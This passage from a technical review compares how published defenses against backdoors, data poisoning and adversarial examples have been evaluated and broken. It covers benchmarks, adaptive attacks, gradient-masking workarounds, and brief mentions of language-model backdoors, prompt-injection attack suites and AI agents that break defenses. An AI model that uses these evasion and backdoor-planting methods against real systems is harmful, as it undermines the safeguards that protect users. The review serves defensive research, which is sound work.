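They also tested their defense against a newer backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, which succeeded only 4.3% of the time. But the attack succeeded only 4.5% of the time against an undefended network trained with the same settings, compared with 49.1% under the attackers' own training settings. They therefore retrained on the filtered data with the attackers' settings, and the attack succeeded 14.1% of the time. The drop from 49.1% to 14.1% is better evidence that the filter helps.

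### What a benchmark can measure

Comparisons between papers are unreliable when each paper uses its own data and training settings. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, Spectral Signatures passed 1 of 24 tests, but passed 9 when the final training was twice as long. Benchmark suites address this by running many defenses against many attacks under the same conditions.

The largest benchmark here is *BackdoorBench* (2024), which includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses. It reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defense, across four datasets, four network types and five poisoning rates. *TrojanZoo* is an older benchmark of the same kind.

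Such a suite can reveal that a defense is weak, but it can't certify that a defense is strong. Let $L$ be the benchmark's list of attacks and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For any defense $d$,

$$\max_{a\in L}\,\text{ASR}(a,d)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,\text{ASR}(a,d)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The benchmark measures the left side, but a defender needs to know the right side. A longer list can only raise the left side or leave it unchanged, and there is no way to tell from the list how far it still is from the right. With only the six static attacks from Case 2 on its list, for example, a benchmark would have ranked SPECTRE as nearly perfect, although an adaptive attack defeated it.

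Adding that adaptive attack to the list corrects SPECTRE's score, but the attack is not adapted to later defenses. Designers can also tune a new defense until it beats every attack on a public list, even without intending to mislead anyone.

A benchmark can also leave out whole categories of attack. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, review backdoors that an attacker builds into the structure of a network, such as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. In one experiment they describe, such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset all the network's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet data, while the rate for an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. A benchmark that contains only ordinary backdoors would therefore make complete retraining look like an almost perfect defense. Childress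 and colleagues note that BackdoorBench has little coverage of structural backdoors. To plant one, an attacker must supply the network design, so this gap matters less to people who design and train their own models.

TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2020, partly addressed the tuning problem. In each round, teams built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and the organizers tested the detectors on models they had kept hidden. A team could still learn the general style of the backdoors in a round, but it couldn't fit its detector to the test models. Later rounds introduced new kinds of backdoor, including structural ones in round 15 in 2024.

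Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that detectors that worked well on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another, such as language models. Adapting a method from one kind to another took the teams a lot of work. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights were fast and did best on small models, but did much worse on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was slower but arguably the most successful approach.

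The program also found that ordinary models can develop "natural" backdoors. For example, a network might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. This makes detection results harder to interpret, because a detector that flags a supposedly clean model may have found a real weakness. Even with hidden test models, though, the backdoors in a round are fixed before the detectors run, so the attacker can't respond to the detectors.

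### Inside an adaptive test from 2026

In an appendix to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their defense against an attacker who adapts to it. The defense attaches a small side branch to the network during training. A link between a trigger and a label is usually simpler to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, so the branch learns the backdoor first. Additional terms in the training loss then push the branch and the main network to learn different things. After training, the defender removes the branch and the backdoor with it. In the main tests against ten existing attacks, this usually brought the attack success rate close to or below 1%.

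In the appendix, the attacker knows the defense, the clean data and the type of network, but can't interfere with the victim's training. This is a sensible threat model for poisoned data. The attacker trains its own network and uses it to adjust a faint pattern on each poisoned image, changing each color value by at most 8 out of 255. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions of this attack, each aimed at a different assumption behind the defense. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

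| What the attacker tries to do | Before the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poisoned images slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the side branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make their latent representations resemble those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

This adaptive test is much more serious than the one for Incompatibility Clustering, because the attacker works out what the defense depends on and tries to remove it. However, the results are less reassuring than they look.

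The first problem is the table's middle column. In the first test, clean accuracy was 88.2% before the defense and 94.5% with it, and in the third it rose from 75.6% to 90.0%. A defense shouldn't improve accuracy that much. The figures from before the defense probably come from the network on which the attacker prepared the poison, which trained for only 10 passes over the data, while the defended networks in the main experiments trained for 200. If so, the table doesn't show how well the poison works on an ordinary network trained from scratch without the defense. The poison might hardly work there either, as happened with Sleeper Agent in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

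Zhu and colleagues themselves attribute the low success rates to patterns that don't transfer well from one trained network to another. A better attacker might fix this weakness in the attack, as Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly did when they attacked ProGNN in Case 5.

The paper's other experiments suggest that the defense is sensitive to the size of its side branch, a weakness the adaptive tests don't cover. The side branch for the main CIFAR-10 network has two blocks of layers, and at that size the defense cut WaNet's success rate to 1.3%. The rate was 81.7% with one block and 80.4% with three. A smaller branch fails to capture a complicated trigger, while a larger one becomes so confident that the defense's weighting rule returns the poisoned images to the main network.

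Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size based on the main network's design, and suggest adjusting it when new attacks appear. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so can't tell whether the size is right. None of the three adaptive attacks uses a complicated trigger like WaNet's. In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues say more complex attacks might challenge the side branch, and leave them to future work.

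## The earlier record of adversarial-example defenses

Researchers were re-testing groups of defenses against adversarial examples about five years before the graph study in Case 5 did the same for poisoning. An attacker who makes adversarial examples leaves the trained model alone and changes only its input. For photographs, the usual limit is again 8 steps out of 255 for each color value. Training adjusts the parameters until the loss falls, while the attacker adjusts the pixels until the loss rises:

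$$x_{i+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves any color value that has gone past the limit back to the limit. This standard attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as with the scores in Case 5.

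### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples. They tested each detector against up to three levels of attacker knowledge: no knowledge of the detector, knowledge of its design but not its parameters, and full knowledge.

Six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. The original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of those attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

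A fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector relied on the black border that almost all MNIST images have. Existing attacks brightened the border slightly, and the detector picked up the change. This difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

The detector that held up best switches off random units in the network over repeated runs and rejects an input if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had they stopped there, the detector could have been reported as passing an adaptive test. Their second attack, designed to fool many randomized copies of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. It had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an attack without the detector,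 but the changes were still invisible.

### Hidden gradients in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading AI conference. They left out two defenses with proofs of robustness and one whose designers claimed only that it worked against attackers who can't see the model. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. The network was still easy to fool, but an attacker could no longer learn how from the gradient. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

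The paper describes three causes of the problem and a workaround for each.

| What spoils the gradient | Example | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable slope | Compressing the image | Compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step |
| Randomness | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation | Redrawing the image with a second network | Search over a different variable, or again use a smooth replacement |

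Thermometer encoding, one of the six defenses that were completely broken, turns each color value from 0 to 1 into a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.62 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds six of the ten thresholds. Lowering it to 0.61 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Lowering it to 0.59, which is within the usual limit of 0.031 on changes to a value, turns the sixth digit into a zero. An attacker can therefore still change the network's input, but can't tell from the gradient which pixels to change.

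The workaround keeps the real encoding when the network classifies the image. Only when computing the gradient does the attacker replace digit $k$ with a ramp:

$$g_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1\big)$$

The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the color value is above the threshold. For the value 0.62, the attacker adds up the loss's gradients with respect to the first six digits, and brightens or darkens the pixel according to the sign of the sum. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps.

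A network with thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack. The new attack reduced this to 0%. The designers reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the combined defense to 67% accuracy, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. This was already a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can and so should never do worse.

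Attacks like those of Athalye and colleagues on adversarial-example defenses need no training run. Theirs took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps each, all on a trained network. Checking the result is even quicker, since it only requires running the altered image through the network once to see whether the label is wrong and confirming that no color value changed too much. Checking a poisoned dataset requires training a network on it.

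### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Adaptive testing became much more common between 2017 and 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses with an adaptive test at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from the small samples in the re-evaluations, and they depend on what counts as a test. For example, Athalye and colleagues wrote that the papers for all nine defenses they examined claimed robustness to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also reported that three of the thirteen defenses they examined had no adaptive analysis, so "nearly all" slightly overstates the share.

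"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes attacks that got past all thirteen defenses it examined. The defenses were chosen from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and the paper reports every one selected. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of them. The attacks could change each color value by at most about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, except for ensemble diversity, where the limit was about 2.5.

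| Defense | How it works | Under the designers' attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Has each of several networks output one digit of a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
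| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Adds a detector for each class | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends other images into the input | About 57% | 43.9% |

Simple changes to the original evaluation broke the ensemble diversity defense. Its designers had tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and then adding a different kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero.

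Mixup Inference reported an adaptive attack, but on an adversarially trained network it lowered accuracy hardly more than the static attack did, a sign that the adaptive attack was poor. Its code averaged the results of several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient at every step. The corrected attack reduced the network's accuracy to 42.5%, barely higher than without the defense.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive of the six. Its designers "seemed to have done everything right," and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. The defense classifies an image and then uses only the detector for the predicted class. The designers' test failed because of one detail in the attack's goal, which was to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even if the classifier had predicted some other class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked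 one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector.

An adaptive test can therefore still be a weak one. Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. A simple attack is easier to fix when it fails, because fewer parts could be at fault.

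Some of the new attacks took a lot of computation. The one on k-Winners-Take-All averages 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image. But the results were easy to confirm. Tramèr and colleagues offered the defenses' designers their code or adversarial examples before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

### Defenses that change during use

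By 2022, a newer family of defenses did extra computation on every input, some to clean up the image before classifying it and others to adjust the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) and found that all nine had lower robust accuracy than reported. One defense's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and another's from 65.1% to 12.6%.

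Croce and colleagues also compared each defense with the same network without the extra computation. Four of the defenses made the network less robust, one made no difference, and four helped. The largest improvement was from 0% to 33.7%, which is more than the "minor" gain they describe. But that defense took 176 times as much computation per image, and the slowest defense took 518 times as long as the plain network. The best adversarially trained networks were far more robust without the extra computation.

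One of the original evaluations had gone wrong even though it used AutoAttack, a respected tool. The designers attacked a similar network and then tested their defense on the resulting images. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, so most of the images in this test were clean. The defense scored 60.9% on them, but only 52.2% on images that had all gone through an attack.

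### AutoAttack and RobustBench

After the first two re-evaluations, researchers tried to set shared standards for evaluating defenses. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a guide with a checklist for avoiding common mistakes, but warned that a useless defense could satisfy every item. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the guide could still get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each defense, so they built AutoAttack.

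AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed on. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting with large steps and halving them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

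One of the PGD versions uses a new loss that avoids a common form of gradient masking. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 400 and the next two classes 200 and 100. The standard loss turns these into probabilities, and the correct class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. AutoAttack's alternative is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

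where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, this is $-200/300$. A network with scores of 4, 2 and 1 makes the same decision and gets the same value, $-2/3$. Inflating the scores therefore no longer hides anything.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense.

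*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. It excludes defenses that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization for each input, because a standard attack can't measure them reliably. These rules exclude many of the defenses in the four re-evaluations. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy found for each defense.

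AutoAttack gives a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks do, which suggests gradient masking. One early warning was for a k-Winners-Take-All model, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered this to 7.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand, since someone can always build a weak defense that stops any given attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) supports this with a recent example, defenses that add "dummy" classes to a network. AutoAttack pushes an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. This is usually a dummy class, which does the defender no harm, so AutoAttack greatly overestimates how robust these defenses are.

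Language models may eventually automate some of the work of designing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break published defenses on their own. The best result in early 2025 was 21% of the real defenses, but models have improved a great deal since.

### What has lasted

Adversarial training, which Case 6 covered as a defense against poison, is the main defense that later attacks have not broken. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured the best-known version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47% against attacks that could change each color value by about 8 steps. The top entry on RobustBench reached 66.6% in 2021. The best entries in the original RobustBench paper were all variants of adversarial training with improvements such as extra data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a record robust accuracy of 75.3%, with 93.6% accuracy on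 clean images.

Defenses with a mathematical proof are safe from new attacks within the limits of the proof. But in 2020 they couldn't match adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the attacker was allowed to make large changes to the input.

Adversarial training gives incomplete protection and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Even against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and the type of change allowed. On ImageNet, their average robust accuracy was only 46.7%, with a limit of 4 steps. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of changes it wasn't trained on.

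AutoAttack was still the standard test in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Researchers in other areas use it too, as in the privacy study *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). But researchers still disagree about how to test defenses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings. It also cites work showing that flawed tests exaggerated the robustness of defenses that clean up images with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The cycle has also reached language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* broke 12 defenses in October 2025.

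### The two records side by side

In the table, a study counts as a mass re-evaluation if it introduced new attacks against several published defenses built on different ideas. This excludes AutoAttack's run on more than 50 models, which used the same attack on all of them. It also excludes the large tests of backdoor defenses against existing attacks, and the attacks on filters in Cases 1 and 2, which each covered one type of defense. The rates of adaptive testing are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of samples.

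| | Adversarial examples | Poisoning and backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Mass re-evaluations | Four (2017, 2018, 2020, 2022) | One, on graph networks (2022) |
| Defenses per study | 10, 9, 13 and 9 | 7 |
| Share of defenses with an adaptive test | Close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018, nearly all by 2020 | About 58% of 183 backdoor papers, mostly from 2023 or later |
| Standing benchmark | RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack and accepts adaptive results | BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo, which use fixed lists of attacks; a public set of altered graphs |
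| Survivors | Adversarial training, after years of outside attacks; defenses with proofs, within their limits | No defense with a comparable record; training against poison has no published break; certificates for small amounts of poison still hold |

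## Why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken

By the count so far, researchers have publicly broken about one in six of the poisoning defenses in a 2022 survey. Only one study has attacked a varied group of poisoning defenses with new methods, compared with four for adversarial-example defenses. Poisoning defenses may be stronger, but there are several other possible explanations, including that the count is too low.

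### Breaks in the tables of attack papers

One paper on adversarial examples is devoted to breaking ten defenses. In poisoning research, a break often appears only in the results table of a paper about a new attack.

Grond, the attack from Case 3, is a good example. Xu, Koffas and colleagues present it as a way to hide a backdoor in a model's parameters, but they also tested it against 17 defenses and report that it got past all of them. Nine repair a trained model, five inspect a model for backdoors, two screen inputs, and one intervenes during training. One of the repair methods, CLP, removes units that can amplify changes in their input unusually strongly. CLP cut the success rate of the blended attack from 100% to 0.5% but left Grond's at about 87%. Grond's resetting step uses CLP's criterion to find such units, so Grond is an adaptive attack on CLP, although the paper's title and abstract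 don't mention CLP.

In the more recent *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) planted an ordinary backdoor, then trained the network further on triggered images with correct labels until the trigger worked only occasionally. Four detectors (Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor) caught the ordinary backdoor but missed the weakened one. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger and scores how well the best one works. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 for the ordinary backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean network. Riaz and Yu attacked only these four defenses, but they also list 24 that had been tested only against attacks with high success rates.

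Whether the detectors failed here is debatable. A trigger that rarely works is less useful to the attacker, who has to keep a copy of the model and search for an input on which the trigger works. Anyone with a copy of a clean model could search for an adversarial example in much the same way. Riaz and Yu reply that some of the backdoor remains, because the search takes fewer steps on the weakened model than on a clean one.

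These two papers would add as many as 15 defenses to the 12 counted earlier, though not all 15 were broken in the strict sense. For example, one defense in Grond's tests intervenes during training, so it requires the defender to control training, but in both papers the attacker controls it. Many of the 15 are also newer than the survey, so they raise the number of broken defenses without necessarily changing the share. But the literature on attacks is large and these are only two papers from it, so the true number is probably well above 12.

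The share of broken defenses may not differ much between the two fields either. In AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark covered below, Carlini and colleagues report that later work showed over thirty published adversarial-example defenses to be ineffective. While building the benchmark, they searched ten years of preprints for adversarial-example defenses. They narrowed 1,652 candidate papers to 211 that certainly described a defense, had public code and differed enough from one another. If all of the thirty or so broken defenses were among the 211, the share would be about 15%, close to the one in six for poisoning.

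These figures are too rough to show which share is higher, especially since papers on adversarial examples must also contain unannounced breaks. Adversarial-example defenses have clearly received more organized scrutiny, with four mass re-evaluations against one for poisoning defenses.

### What one attempt costs

The computation required is an obvious reason for the lack of organized effort, because every test of a poisoned dataset requires training a network, while an attack on a test image doesn't.

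The difference is easy to estimate for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. One unit of work here is one gradient computation for one image. Xu, Koffas and colleagues train their networks for 200 passes over the data, which takes $50{,}000\times200$, or 10 million units.

| Task | Units of work |
|---|---|
| One gradient step on one test image | 1 |
| A 100-step attack on 1,000 test images | 100,000 |
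| Training one network | 10 million |
| Preparing poison with five training runs, then training one victim | 60 million |
| Retraining after each of 250 changes to the poison | 2.5 billion |

The fourth row corresponds roughly to *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the gradient matching of Case 6 to backdoors. Jin and colleagues used this attack to test Incompatibility Clustering. The attacker trains a network, then adjusts the poison for 250 steps, retraining the network on the poisoned data four times along the way so that it stays similar to the one the victim will end up with. The row assumes that each retraining takes as long as the first training. It ignores the 250 steps, which take little compute because they involve only a small part of the data.

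Shortcuts like this save a lot of work, but the poisoning attack still takes 600 times as much as the test-time attack. The runs by Abad and colleagues took over 170 days in all, or about an hour and a half each on average. At that rate, six training runs take nine hours, while the test-time attack would take about a minute. Poisoning results also vary from one training run to the next, so an attacker may need several runs to tell whether an idea helped. Testing one idea can therefore take a day, which makes trial and error much slower.

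Some defenses take even longer to attack. The defense in Case 6 that trains against poison takes over four hours per network. Repeating its designers' 20 attempts would take more than 80 hours, even if the attacker prepared all the poison on a single network. This may be part of why no one has published a break of it.

The history of the field also fits this explanation. The two most thorough attempts to break defenses against poisoned data used models that are quick to train. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers (Case 1), and Mujkanovic and colleagues used small graph networks (Case 5). Qi and colleagues attacked filters for image networks, but they designed their poison by hand instead of searching for it.

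But the compute required can't be the whole explanation. Researchers with enough compute to compare existing attacks over thousands of training runs also have enough to develop new ones. Some attacks on adversarial-example defenses also take a lot of compute. The one on k-Winners-Take-All used about two million gradients per image, so attacking five images took as much compute as training a CIFAR-10 network.

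Nearly 60% of backdoor defenses act on a finished model. An attacker can train one backdoored network and try it, or new triggers for it, against many of these defenses. If training were the main obstacle, such defenses should make up an unusually large share of the broken ones. Of the 12 broken defenses counted earlier, seven (58%) act on the trained model or its inputs, which is no more than their share of the field. The papers on Grond and weakened backdoors would raise that figure, but both set out to attack trained models, so they can't show whether training is the main obstacle.

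Rando and colleagues point out that only a few companies can afford to repeat a language model's full training run.

### Disputed threat models

Attacks on adversarial-example defenses for CIFAR-10 usually follow a standard setup, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can change each color value by at most 8 steps. Poisoning attacks have no such standard. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three situations: the victim trains a network from scratch, fine-tunes a downloaded one, or outsources the training. In each, the attacker may or may not know the training data, the model, and the inputs on which the attack is meant to make the model fail. That makes $3\times2^3=24$ combinations, before specifying how much data the attacker can change.

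This variety makes breaks easier to dispute. One could fairly object that Tan and Shokri's attack on Spectral Signatures assumes control of the training, though that objection doesn't apply to the attack by Qi and colleagues. The variety also makes it hard to attack ten defenses in one study, because a fair test of one may be an unfair test of another.

However, a possible dispute over threat models seldom stops a team from publishing. The team can present its work as a new attack with its own threat model, so it doesn't have to show that it stayed within anyone else's. Differences in threat models therefore better explain why so many breaks are hard to find than why there might be few of them.

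### No counterpart to AutoAttack

Anyone with a trained image classifier can use AutoAttack as a respectable first test. No one seems to have built a counterpart for poisoning. Such a tool would have to take the defender's whole training procedure as input and run it many times. Abad and colleagues call for a public list of baseline results and a leaderboard that researchers maintain together. Those would make comparisons easier, but a leaderboard of existing attacks would still be a static test.

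Suites of adaptive attacks are possible even where attacks are hard to standardize. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. On one agent, five of the defenses tested kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacks raised that rate against four of them.

The lack of an attack suite can't explain how the gap began, though. Carlini and Wagner broke ten adversarial-example detectors in 2017, and the study of hidden gradients followed in 2018, two years before AutoAttack existed. Researchers were already in the habit of testing adversarial-example defenses before they had a suite, although a suite makes it easier to keep doing so.

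### A few specialists

Carlini and colleagues cite five works for their figure of over thirty broken defenses. Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of those works and of the 2018 study, which is not one of the five. Much of the difference between the two fields could therefore be due to what a few people chose to work on.

Academic incentives also matter. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution. An attack paper usually has to show a flaw that many defenses share to be published, which is why the re-evaluations cover nine, ten or thirteen defenses at a time. It is harder to assemble a set like that for poisoning, because threat models differ and experiments are slow. It is easier to write a paper about a new attack that happens to defeat several defenses.

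No one has counted the researchers who specialize in breaking either kind of defense, so this explanation rests on author lists. It is still plausible, because people who tried to break poisoning defenses tended to succeed without unusual resources. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, broke one in about half an hour.

A lack of public code is a less likely obstacle. About 80% of the papers in Abad and colleagues' review come with code. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of their 211 papers on adversarial-example defenses, after a few hours of work on each.

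### Defenses that fail without an attack

Another possibility is that many poisoning defenses are too weak to be worth attacking. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, all but one of the defenses failed on ImageNet-1K against attacks that weren't adapted to them. The researchers also ran 13 defenses on clean CIFAR-100 data, and four left the network with less than 40% accuracy, compared with at least 72% without a defense. One of the four, AIBD, left it with 3.6%. These figures are for default settings, and tuning would probably improve some of them.

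The weakness of poisoning defenses probably doesn't explain why fewer have been publicly broken, even though it would make sense not to spend weeks on an adaptive attack against a defense that ruins the model anyway. Researchers attacked weak adversarial-example defenses too. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 were already much less effective than reported against an attacker who knew nothing about them. The large comparison of poisoning defenses by Abad and colleagues also appeared only in 2025, too late to have discouraged earlier attacks. Some researchers may have noticed the same problems earlier and moved on without publishing, but there is no record of that.

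### An attacker who has to move first

Finally, some poisoning defenses may really be harder to break. A data-only attacker has to release the poison before the model exists, while an attacker who makes adversarial examples can study the finished model.

The advantage this gives the defender is smaller than it looks. The attacker still knows the defense and can rehearse against it. What the attacker can't know is how chance will affect the victim's training, for instance through the network's random starting values. Let $r$ stand for these random choices, and let $S(p,r)$ be the success rate of poison $p$ when training turns out that way. Then

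$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[S(p,r)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max_{p}S(p,r)\big]$$

The left side is the best result for an attacker who must commit before training, and the right side is the result for one who knows $r$ in advance. The difference is how much protection the defender gets because the attacker has to move first.

Suppose training produces one of two networks with equal probability. Poison A works 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, and poison B does the reverse. An attacker who knows which network training will produce succeeds 90% of the time, while one who has to guess succeeds 50% of the time. If poison C works 70% of the time on both networks, the attacker who doesn't know can use it, which reduces the defender's advantage from 40 percentage points to 20.

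There is evidence for both parts of this example. Poison often failed to transfer between networks in Zhu and colleagues' tests of decoy shortcuts. It also often failed to transfer between copies of ProGNN, but preparing it on several copies mostly solved that problem. Sleeper Agent also worked without knowledge of the victim's random starting values. Against undefended networks, altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 16 steps per color value made its trigger work on 73% to 85% of images from the source class, depending on the type of network. With 0.1% of the images altered, the rate was about 25%.

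The most direct comparison is also evidence against a large advantage for poisoning defenses. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the same seven graph defenses in both ways, adapting the attack did almost exactly as much damage under poisoning as at test time. An attacker who controls training doesn't have this handicap, because they see the finished model before the customer does.

A theoretical result gives defenders more hope. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker can plant a trigger rule that no defender could work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. The rule might be something more complicated than a fixed pattern, such as a style of writing. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot make the rule impossible to work out if it affects training only through the labels of the poisoned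 examples.

The proof turns the attack against itself. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ counts as triggered and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's labeled examples of this rule. Training on them produces a model, and $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is a working test for the trigger. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of comparable examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. For instance, if 500 examples are enough to plant a backdoor that is wrong on at most 5% of triggered and 5% of ordinary inputs, a defender with 500 such examples can expect a detector that is about as accurate. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

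Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more accurate together as examples were added. When the secret was a long random key, both stayed at chance.

However, the theorem assumes the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, and getting those is usually the hard part. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the trigger, as in Sleeper Agent, or who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as other researchers have already done with cryptographic backdoors. So the result shows that a good defense against some data-only attackers is possible in principle, but it doesn't show whether the published defenses are good.

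To show that published defenses benefit because the attacker has to move first, researchers would need to measure how much weaker attacks become when the attacker can't predict the training exactly. They could choose a sample of defenses in advance, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did, and attack each one twice. In the first test, the attacker would know the victim's random choices and could reproduce the training exactly. In the second, the attacker would not know them but could prepare the poison on many copies of the model. If the second attack remained much weaker after a serious effort, the order of moves would be protecting the defense. The researchers would also have to publish the attacks that failed.

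Certified defenses, such as the detector in *RPP* (2026), don't depend on such tests, because their proofs cover every attack within stated limits.

### AI agents as attackers

If specialists are scarce, AI agents could do some of their work. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents can break adversarial-example defenses on their own. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The agent succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

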